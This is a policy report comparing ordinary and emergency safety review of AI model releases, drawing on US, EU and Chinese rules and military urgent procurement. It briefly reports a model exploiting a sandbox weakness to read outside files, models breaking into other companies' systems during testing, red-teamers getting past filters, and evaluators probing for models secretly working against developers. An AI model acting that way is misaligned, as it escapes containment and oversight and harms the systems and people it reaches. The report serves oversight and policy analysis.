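# Ordinary and emergency safety review for AI model releases

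## What a two-track review of AI releases is

A two-track review of AI releases is a system with two ways to approve a new AI model for release outside the company that built it. In ordinary times, the model has to pass a full safety review. When a named authority declares an emergency, the company can instead use a shorter review that drops or postpones some of the steps. Medicine and military procurement already have urgent routes of this kind, and much of what anyone can say about an emergency track for AI comes from those fields.

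The second track is for emergencies. In a hypothetical case, attackers are exploiting a flaw in the records software of several hundred hospitals, and the vendor has no working fix. An AI developer has just trained a model that could probably find the flaw in the code and write a repair, but nobody outside the company may use it yet because its safety review has three weeks left. If that is the only kind of review, the hospitals have to wait unless somebody breaks the rule. A second track would let an official declare an emergency, and whether the vendor's engineers get the model this week would then depend on a smaller set of tests.

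Most of the pieces of this story already exist. SecurityWeek's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software* describes how the security firm Aisle ran an automated analyzer on OpenEMR, a records system that holds data on more than 200 million patients. The analyzer found 39 problems, including two that would have let any logged-in attacker take over a database. No public report confirms an attack through an OpenEMR flaw, so the fixes seem to have come in time. But in March 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in F5 BIG-IP, security software that many hospitals run, the American Hospital Association reported (AHA, 2026). When the flaw became public in October, it was described as one that could knock a system offline. New information later showed that it let attackers run their own code.

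The model in the story also has a real counterpart. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that it described as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

### Releases, evaluations, safeguards and scaffolds

In this report, a release is any step that makes a model available to people outside its developer. The developer may give a few selected users access, open a service to the public, or let anyone download the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A review is the set of tests and decisions that comes before a release.

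The core of a review is the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, especially what could cause serious harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran Mythos Preview through two simulated multistep cyberattacks, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, concludes that they could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It also concludes, with some stated uncertainty, that they could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

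Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get a model to do, such as training it to refuse, filtering requests, or checking who holds an account. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic opened to the public in June 2026, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), that model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous requests. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers intervene in under 5% of sessions, and admitted that some of the requests they catch are harmless.

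A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's program for defending critical software, describes one that helps Claude map a codebase, start subagents to scan it, sort the findings and write them up. Scaffolds matter to a reviewer because the same weights can do much more with a good one. When Anthropic gave its models a file-based memory for the card game Slay the Spire, Fable 5's play improved three times as much as Opus 4.8's. A test with a poor scaffold may therefore understate what users will later be able to do with the model.

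"Is the model safe?" is therefore a badly specified question, because the risks depend on how the model is offered. In September, Anthropic was offering the same weights in three ways. Fable 5.1 was open to everyone, with filters on high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 went to vetted people and organizations, with some of those filters relaxed. Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to check, ran on Mythos 5.1 and was available to every enterprise customer. The risk with the public version is that someone gets around the filters. With the vetted version, a trusted user might misuse the model or lose control of an account. The scanner exposes less of the model, but a list of flaws in someone else's code would also be useful to an attacker. Releasing downloadable weights would be a fourth case and the hardest to undo, since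 the developer cannot recall copies or keep its filters running on other people's machines.

For the hospital vendor, a scanner with an engineer checking each patch might be enough. Reviewers could approve that setup on much less evidence than they would need for a general release of the same weights.

### Four designs for a review

Rules on AI releases differ in whether a developer must undergo a review and in what determines how thorough it is.

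Under the loosest design, no review is compulsory. On paper, American federal policy works this way. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), invites developers to show their models to the government and disclaims any licensing requirement. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers may decline. Critics doubt that developers feel free to do so. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company had planned to launch openly but first gave to a small group of partners at the government's request. Because OpenAI agreed to this, the episode does not prove that a licensing requirement exists, but it does show that a voluntary review can delay a release.

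A second design puts every frontier model, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time, through the same compulsory review. In *Check Before Launch*, written for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that each model should undergo an independent evaluation before launch and stay off the market if it fails. According to Tech Policy Press, some administration officials had likened their own plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, before the signed order ruled out such a scheme. The standard objection is that review would be too slow, and Sexton concedes that developers ship models every few months while agencies such as the FDA can take years. He proposes giving defenders of critical infrastructure access before the public, and making decisions temporary and reversible where possible. These measures would help the hospitals somewhat, but they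 would give nobody the power to shorten the review.

The depth of a review can also depend on the risk that the model poses. The executive order has a simple version of this. The National Security Agency decides whether a model's cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. If they do, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, the organizations that receive a model ahead of the public. A model below the threshold skips that step. The threshold does not depend on how urgently anyone needs the model. The order is therefore both voluntary and risk-based, and real policies mix these designs.

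The last design lets the urgency of the need set the depth, and a two-track review is its simplest form. Medicine has an example in emergency use authorization, by which the FDA can allow a product in a declared emergency before full approval. Cybersecurity has a related rule for patches. Clearwater, a security consultancy, explains that the US directive BOD 26-04 sorts each software flaw by four questions:

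- whether the affected system faces the public internet
- whether the flaw is on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to exploit
- whether an attacker could automate the exploit
- whether a successful attack gives partial or total control

The answers put the flaw in a tier, which sets the deadline for a fix, from three calendar days to the next scheduled upgrade. The directive binds only federal civilian agencies. Its second question is the most interesting here because the answer can change overnight without any change to the software.

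The word "emergency" also appears in AI bills with nearly the opposite meaning. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, a licensed auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it within 72 hours, and the Secretary of Commerce can then suspend or restrict the model. An expedited review is meant to let a model be released sooner, while this power, as Sexton describes it, stops a model.

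### Risk and urgency

Risk concerns the harm a model could do, while urgency concerns the harm people suffer as they wait for the model. Either can be present without the other, but people easily confuse them because both come up when the stakes are high.

Biology provides an example of high risk with little urgency. Anthropic tested its Mythos-class models on predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using viruses that carry gene therapies. The models outperformed specialized protein models, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The company warned that the same skill could help someone design dangerous viruses. A gene-therapy laboratory that gets such a model three weeks late loses three weeks of work, which is a real loss but not an emergency.

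A release can also be urgent but carry little risk. If the attack also flooded the hospital's switchboard, for example, the hospital might need a developer's small, unreleased model that same day to transcribe calls and route them to the right ward. The model could hardly help anyone carry out an attack, so a review that scales with risk would clear it quickly without an emergency rule. An expedited track therefore matters mostly when risk and urgency are both high, which is also when cutting tests is most dangerous.

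A model that can find a software flaw for the vendor can usually find it for an attacker too. Mythos Preview found a weakness in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices, and built a working attack that would let someone forge the certificates that authenticate a bank's website. Anthropic disclosed this in a May report, after the library was patched. In the same report, it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. It limited Mythos Preview to about 50 partners and its own work.

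Safeguards do not fully resolve the conflict, because they may block the ability that the emergency calls for. In June the public Fable 5 handed flagged cybersecurity requests to the weaker model, so it would have been a poor tool for the vendor's engineers. By September Anthropic had relaxed this restriction. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for flaws in source code, though its filters still cover other risky cyber work. Each such change leaves fewer emergencies in which somebody needs an unreleased or unfiltered model.

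A crisis does not by itself make the need for a particular model urgent. The model must also shorten the crisis by more than the tools already on sale would, and the evidence that Anthropic's Mythos would do so is mixed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details that would let outsiders check. However, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times what it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. That comparison leaves out rival companies' models. The security firm XBOW compared a wider range of models on its own test of attacks on websites, and rated Mythos Preview well ahead of the rest. Anthropic seems to have the stronger case on finding flaws as of that spring, though much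 of the evidence reached the public through the company itself.

Schneier's other complaint, that almost none of the flaws had a patch, is harder to answer. Anthropic reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, and by late May they had patched 75. The company blamed the early date, some undercounting and overworked maintainers, and said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Business customers using the already released Claude Opus 4.7 had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. An official weighing the hospital case would want to know which step is holding up the repair. If the delay comes from testing and installing the patch at several hundred sites, getting the model three weeks earlier may save very little time.

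### What an emergency track needs

A workable emergency track has five parts: a trigger, a reduced set of evidence, limits on use, a rule for later changes, and an end date.

The trigger for emergency review is a test written in advance, together with an authority that can formally find that events meet it. Ordinary hurry must not be enough to meet the test. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, and that it accepted overly broad filters to do so. Any developer might say the same at any time. An entry on CISA's list of exploited flaws would be a better basis for a trigger, because the developer does not control it.

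The reduced set of evidence determines which tests the model must still pass and which can wait. Anthropic's review of its September models covers seven areas, including cybersecurity and the model's own welfare, and its tests of general safeguards include one for political bias. For engineers repairing hospital code, the political bias results could wait, but the review would still need results on whether the model stays inside its assigned environment. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off space where it was working, to read files elsewhere. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but a repeat would be more serious on a hospital network.

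Limits on use make up for some of the missing evidence. They cover who may have the model, for which tasks, with which safeguards, and what records the developer keeps. The White House order already lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help obtaining cybersecurity tools, including the strongest models where appropriate. In the hospital case, the limits might allow only the vendor's engineers to use the model, only on the vendor's own code, and require a person to approve each patch.

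An approval covers a particular combination of weights, safeguards and scaffold. If the developer later retrains the model, loosens a filter or adds a harness that scans many systems at once, the test results may no longer apply to the system the engineers are using. The rule for later changes specifies which of these the developer may make alone and which require another review.

Finally, the permission lapses on a set date unless the model has passed the full review by then. It lapses even if nobody has found fault with the model, which distinguishes an end date from a withdrawal such as the export controls that took two Anthropic models out of public use in June 2026. In the hospital case, the date is easy to choose because the full review had only three weeks left. Without an end date, a developer that holds the short approval has little reason to finish the long review.

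### Where matters stand in December 2026

In the United States, the White House completed a voluntary review framework in August but has not published it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed the text only to selected companies. Bills in Congress would require evaluations before release or let officials suspend a dangerous model, but none has become law, as Tam notes in *United States*. No federal statute appears to create an expedited track for frontier models. Six companies that signed a separate White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

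## The ordinary review and how long it takes

No federal statute specifies what a full review of a frontier model includes. Ordinarily, the developer runs its own tests, then gives outside testers access to the model. Since the summer of 2026, the federal government can also examine the strongest models for up to 30 days before release. Only the government's review has a published time limit. The developer decides how long the other steps last.

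### From first test to release

Under the federal framework, the National Security Agency (NSA) first decides whether a model needs a review. Developers can ask about a model during development, but the order sets no deadline for the answer. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the model will face review. A public threshold would make this possible. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations of training compute, which a developer can calculate in advance. But as De Mooy also points out, further training with little compute can change what a model can do without moving it over the threshold. Testing the capability directly, as the NSA does, avoids this problem, but the developer has to wait for the result.

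The capability evaluations come next. The developer's own staff run most of them, and they produce scores and a judgment about whether the model could seriously help, for example, someone building a weapon. Agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, take more work to test than chatbots. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the final booking was correct. An agent can pass that check despite making a huge mistake along the way, which a tester will find only by going through all the steps.

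An evaluation can also cause harm. Nolan (2026) reported that by early August 2026 three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) had each disclosed that one of their models broke into another company's systems during safety testing. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In October three federal agencies published voluntary practices for such tests. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, a developer following them would assess the risks before an evaluation and start only once its leadership is satisfied. This adds a step before testing, but a halt disrupts the schedule more, because the developer must either hold back any model that needs those tests or release it with some of the evidence missing.

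Testers also attack the safeguards. They try to persuade the model to drop its refusals, or disguise requests so that the filters miss them. They then list the methods that worked so the developer can try to block them. This step has no clear stopping point, because a team that finds nothing in ten days may be facing good filters or may have needed more time to find a method that works. The attacks also have to come late in the review, because reviewers can learn little about the released filter by testing last month's version.

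Outside testers repeat some of this work and add their own. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. In October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Private evaluators can get much deeper access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

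- Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will run two assessments, on alignment and on monitoring, centered on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training, mostly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

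Depending on the task, the evaluators can see unfinished versions of a model, source code and training data. Much of this work continues throughout a model's training, so it does not fit neatly into the few weeks before launch. It also depends on the developer's goodwill because, as the Associated Press points out, the big AI companies can limit the evaluators' access or do without their evaluations.

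The developer then has to use the results to argue in writing that release is acceptable. Safety engineers call this argument a safety case. AI companies usually publish a looser document called a system card, which reports the tests and the company's conclusions. Readers of Anthropic's September card can see where the company draws conclusions about biological weapons from the test results, even if they doubt that step. De Mooy wants the government to be required to give developers a similar written explanation of its evidence, reasoning and standard when it restricts a model.

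The last step is the decision whether to release the model. In the United States, the company's leadership makes this decision and can choose not to release it. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on November 30 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their companies' decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their standards. The weakness of this arrangement is that the people who judge the evidence also stand to lose from a delay.

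Several of these steps overlap, so adding their lengths would overstate the total. The public evidence on timing is thin and old. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for evaluations that had earlier taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release that month. Developers now review far more capable models, which probably need more testing, though better tools may have made the tests faster.

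### The 30 days in Executive Order 14409

The White House order of June 2 gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark measures the cyber capabilities of AI models and sets the threshold above which a model is a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes that designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Through the framework, a developer can find out whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners that will get early access.

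The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". News reports often shorten this to 30 days before release, which most readers would take to mean public release. If a developer plans to give trusted partners a model on March 31, for example, the government can have it from March 1. If the partners then work with it for a month before the public launch, the launch comes about 60 days after the government first got access.

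The final text sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so officials could finish in three days if they chose. A draft in May reportedly gave the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. In the hospital case, the government could waive the remaining three weeks without any emergency rule if they were part of its own review period, but the order would not help if they were for the developer's own tests.

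De Mooy objects that the order doesn't specify when the review period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when time runs out. A developer could not use the order to sue over a slow review, because its closing provisions rule out any enforceable right against the government. In principle the developer does not need such a right, since it can withdraw from the review. The section on frontier models ends with a clause that it does not "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. That clause limits only what agencies can do under this section. Congress could still create a licensing requirement, and agencies keep their powers under other laws, including the export controls that shut off two Anthropic models in June.

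The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, and the order would give the government no right to see it. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift in federal policy from the safety of AI systems toward security against attacks. It also warns that the criteria may be too narrow, or the review too short, to find the risks.

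### The framework finalized in August

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The Next Web reported that the unpublished framework, unlike the benchmark, is not classified. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported at the time that the White House had also not said when companies would start using it.

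Nearly everything else the public knows about the contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) relies on such sources to describe a framework that covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. A covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the sources said the text doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. At the August briefing, the government reportedly encouraged companies to hand over models as close to finished as possible.

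If that last detail is right, it affects how long a review takes. A developer that shares an early version can run its own tests while the government runs others, but the government's results may not hold for the version that users get. Testing a nearly finished model gives more useful results, but most of the developer's own work is over by then, so the 30 days are more likely to add to the total time.

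The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the case for review before release is stronger for open models than for any service that a company can switch off. The sources told Axios that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia, whose chief executive advocates open models, had staff at the White House meetings. The reporting does not show that Nvidia asked for the exclusion.

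Accounts also differ on who saw the text in advance. Semafor reported on the day of the briefing that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see details. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Both reports could be true if the draft differed from the final version. Semafor added that the framework would probably mirror evaluations the government was already running. If so, less changed in August than one might expect from the secrecy.

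The rules may change again soon. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter in October that gives it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Counted from the task force's first meeting on October 15, that period ends on February 12, 2027. The task force has commissioned a report on cyber, biological and control risks from the president's science advisers. According to a White House account, it did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

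### The government's testers

The main civilian testing office is in the Commerce Department. Until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under earlier agreements, its parent institute gets access to major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the government in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

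CAISI has $10 million a year for this work, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in since then. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the findings, while others expect it to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

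CAISSI has also stopped publishing its assessments. According to De Mooy, the change followed a reported instruction from the administration a few days after the June order. Outsiders cannot tell how many models the office has tested this year, how long the tests took, or whether any result changed a release.

The NSA has more resources, but its role has drawn a different objection. Its director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency can catch an error. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The paper acknowledges that another assessor would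 add time, which matters when the whole period is 30 days.

The order in which testers get a model also affects the length of a review. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the official reason, which is that American systems should be secure before partners see the model. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British testers. When two institutes test one after the other, a developer that wants both results has to wait for both to finish, and many will launch without the second. On October 12 Britain's AI minister announced that AISI would again get models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When asked how long the arrangement would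 last, he acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot count on it being permanent.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement with the president. It is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

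At a meeting on December 3 the signatories and the task force put dates on these promises. CNA lists them from a White House statement:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

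The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. According to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian account of the same statement, the controls will also cover cyber and biological security, and the companies will coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The full list of "critical areas" that the controls must monitor is not yet settled, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Semafor.

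None of these milestones makes a release wait for the auditor, so a company could meet every date and still launch a model that its auditor had doubts about. Oddly, the auditor is also due a month before the standards it would presumably check. Even so, the accord has had some effect. OpenAI counts its agreements with the four outside evaluators toward its commitments under the accord, and those evaluators will see more of OpenAI's models than the executive order offers the government.

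### Duties in the European Union and China

The EU has made part of the review compulsory. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model above the compute threshold is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. The developer does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

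In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how a developer can show that it meets these duties. A company that signs the code sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time of release. It can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and hands over an interim version first. This ordinary review lets a developer postpone some paperwork, but it still has to finish the testing on time.

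Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before publicly launching a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, the assessment should include a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a pass rate of at least 90% on sampled answers. Many of the risks listed in the standard concern content, such as political subversion and discrimination, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into hospital software. The rules are a review of public services more than of models, since they exempt models that a company uses only internally.

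### Whether vetting should be compulsory

Americans who want compulsory vetting argue mainly that a developer can leave a voluntary review just when it becomes useful, since a company whose model does badly in the government's tests has the strongest reason to stop cooperating. The compulsory evaluation that Sexton proposes for Third Way would prevent developers from withdrawing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also wants vetting to be compulsory. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, adds that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

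The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favors voluntary testing. The White House order reflects the same preference, and its opening section credits America's lead in AI partly to the refusal to burden developers with regulation. The practical argument is that models change faster than rules do, and that a compulsory review can move only as fast as the office that runs it. That is a serious worry given CAISSI's budget and turnover. Companies may also share more when no licensing authority could use the information against them. OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators give this argument some support, but not much, because OpenAI made them under political pressure and after its agents had broken into another company.

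The difference between voluntary and compulsory review is also smaller than it sounds. The voluntary review can already delay a launch, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and a compulsory review could have limits that the voluntary one lacks. De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable, but wants it to have a fixed maximum length, a short list of possible outcomes and a right of appeal. If the period runs out, De Mooy would let the developer release the model unless the government can name a legal power to stop it.

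The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again before they deploy a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological risks as well as cyber threats, filling the gap in the executive order. It would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

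Such a default protects developers from a slow agency, but it makes the thoroughness of safety review depend on the agency's staffing. If five companies submit models in the same month and the reviewers can handle three, the other two models may legally be released without a finished review. Without the default, those two would have to wait, which is the delay that opponents of compulsory vetting fear. More reviewers would help under either rule, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money.

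## Urgent procurement in the armed forces

The US armed forces have an ordinary way of buying equipment, which often takes more than a decade, and an urgent one, which is supposed to deliver within two years. In the ordinary process, the services first agree on what the equipment must do. They then request money from Congress, in a budget they start preparing about two years ahead, and pay for development and testing. By law, a major program cannot go into full production until it has finished operational testing, in which troops use the equipment under realistic conditions. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that major programs needed almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first version.

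Troops in a war cannot wait years for equipment. *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a training page from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, quotes a saying that an 80% solution in seven or eight weeks is much more valuable than a 95% solution in two years. Whether that is right depends on what the 80% solution lacks. A radio with a shorter range than planned is a nuisance, but a truck that tips over can kill its crew.

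The Pentagon's current procurement framework has six pathways, including one for software, and since 2026 the Pentagon has also had separate rules for AI, so describing the system as two tracks is a simplification. The urgent pathway is the closest military counterpart to an expedited review, and it draws on decades of experience.

### From request to final decision

The Department of Defense instruction *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2019), usually cited as DoDI 5000.81, sets the rules for the urgent pathway. It covers equipment that can reach troops in under two years. The estimated cost may not exceed $525 million for development and testing, or $3.065 billion for purchases, in 2020 dollars.

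A commander starts the process by describing a gap that endangers troops or a mission. If the gap affects more than one service, the request is called a joint urgent operational need when the operation is under way and a joint emergent operational need when it is only expected. The Joint Staff must then validate the request by confirming the need and its urgency. Each service validates the requests that concern it alone.

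A small office, the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, assigns a validated joint request to one of the services. That service immediately appoints a program manager to run the purchase and a milestone decision authority, the official who must approve each stage. The program manager compares possible solutions, including equipment already on sale in the United States or abroad. The Department of Defense instruction requires this comparison to consider the risk to the commander if nothing effective arrives by the requested date. Reviews of AI models have no standard place for the equivalent information. System cards usually describe the risks of releasing a model, with little about the risks to people who would go without it.

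The service is also not supposed to use the urgent procedures if the normal budget process could deliver the equipment in an acceptable time, and the Pentagon's head of acquisition can move any program to another pathway. Nobody budgeted for the new need, so the funds generally have to come from other programs, whose managers have good reason to question whether the request is really urgent. An AI developer that asked for an expedited review would face no such resistance, since a faster launch costs its rivals money rather than its own departments.

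Before development starts, the official with decision authority checks whether the equipment can reach troops within two years without much development work, whether it uses proven technology, and whether the Pentagon can buy it at a fixed price. The official can waive any of these conditions. If the full solution would take too long, the official can order a partial one and let work on the full one continue.

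Testing is shorter in an urgent program. A normal program has a master plan for all its tests, while an urgent one can usually use a brief plan that lists the schedule, the kinds of test, the setting and the equipment needed. The testers still assess performance, safety and the chance of surviving an attack. But the Department of Defense does not require the program to fix every fault they find, even a safety fault, before troops get the equipment. The decision authority consults the users and decides which faults must be fixed and which risks to accept. The troops then receive a description of the known hazards so that they can adapt. For example, drivers who know that a truck tips easily can keep off soft embankments.

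The urgent pathway therefore relaxes the duty to fix faults more than the duty to look for them. An expedited review of an AI model could do the same. The engineers repairing the hospital software might accept a model that sometimes proposes broken patches if they knew how often this happened and checked each patch, but they could not prepare for a fault nobody had tested for.

After delivery, the program manager has to assess how the equipment performs, if possible by sending testers into the field. Within a year of the start of regular use, the service appoints an official to recommend what should happen to it. The official looks at performance, accidents and long-term needs, and has three options:

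- end the program and dispose of the equipment
- keep the equipment for the current operation, with a new decision at least every two years
- turn it into a normal program with its own place in the budget

The head of the service has four months to decide after getting the recommendation, but the rule sets no deadline for the recommendation itself, and the equipment stays in use in the meantime. The service can also renew the second option any number of times. These terms are weaker than permission that expires automatically, and they would let a busy organization keep half-tested equipment for years. But automatic expiry could take armor away from troops still under fire because someone missed a deadline.

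### The rapid acquisition statute

When other laws stand in the way, the Secretary of Defense can use a statute that Congress rewrote in 2022 from a provision of 2002, the U.S. Code's *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities*. As amended through December 2024, it generally covers equipment that can reach troops in two to 24 months. The Secretary or the Deputy Secretary has to find in writing that the equipment is urgently needed to correct one of the following:

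- a documented deficiency that has caused combat casualties or probably will
- a documented deficiency that affects a current or expected operation and could lead to deaths or the failure of a critical mission
- a deficiency that, because of a cyberattack, has caused mission failure, deaths, destruction of property or economic effects, or probably will if nobody corrects it

The cyber trigger is broad because the U.S. Code sets no minimum for the economic effects. It covers both offensive and defensive tools, so the Secretary could probably use it to buy an AI model for defending military hospitals. It would not help the software vendor in the hypothetical case, because the statute applies to Pentagon acquisitions and does not permit anyone else to use an unreleased model.

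Once the Secretary has made the finding, a senior official takes charge, with a goal of awarding a contract within 15 days. This official can waive laws and regulations on requirements, testing, production and the choice of suppliers if they would needlessly slow the purchase, but not the statute's own conditions, civil or criminal penalties, or the laws on how agencies spend public money. Spending under each of the three triggers cannot exceed $200 million a year. The Secretary must tell the defense committees of Congress within 15 days of a finding about casualties or a cyberattack, and at least 10 days before a finding about an operation takes effect.

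An operational assessment is still required, and the official who decides on deployment must be told of any way the equipment falls short of the original request. But the Pentagon's procedures may not make a deficiency found in that assessment the determining factor in the decision. The official can hold the equipment back because of a failed test, but the Pentagon cannot write a rule under which failure automatically blocks deployment. Congress evidently wanted to stop testers from vetoing something that troops badly needed. Copying this restriction into an AI review would be risky because it would rule out the most useful kind of safety threshold, one that the developer and the officials agree on before they know the result or feel the pressure of the emergency.

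If troops get urgently procured equipment before operational testing is complete, the Pentagon's independent test director has a right to the operational records needed to finish the testing. For AI, the equivalent would be a right for outside evaluators to see incident reports and usage records after an early release.

### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 replaced

The recent reforms changed the ordinary track far more than the urgent one. In a memo of August 20, 2025, the Pentagon's leaders ordered the department to abolish the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the joint process for setting military requirements, within 120 days. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* explains that this returned the job to the individual services after 22 years. On November 7, Secretary Pete Hegseth renamed the Defense Acquisition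 System the Warfighting Acquisition System and put it on what his memo called a "wartime footing", according to *From DAS to WAS* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Covington.

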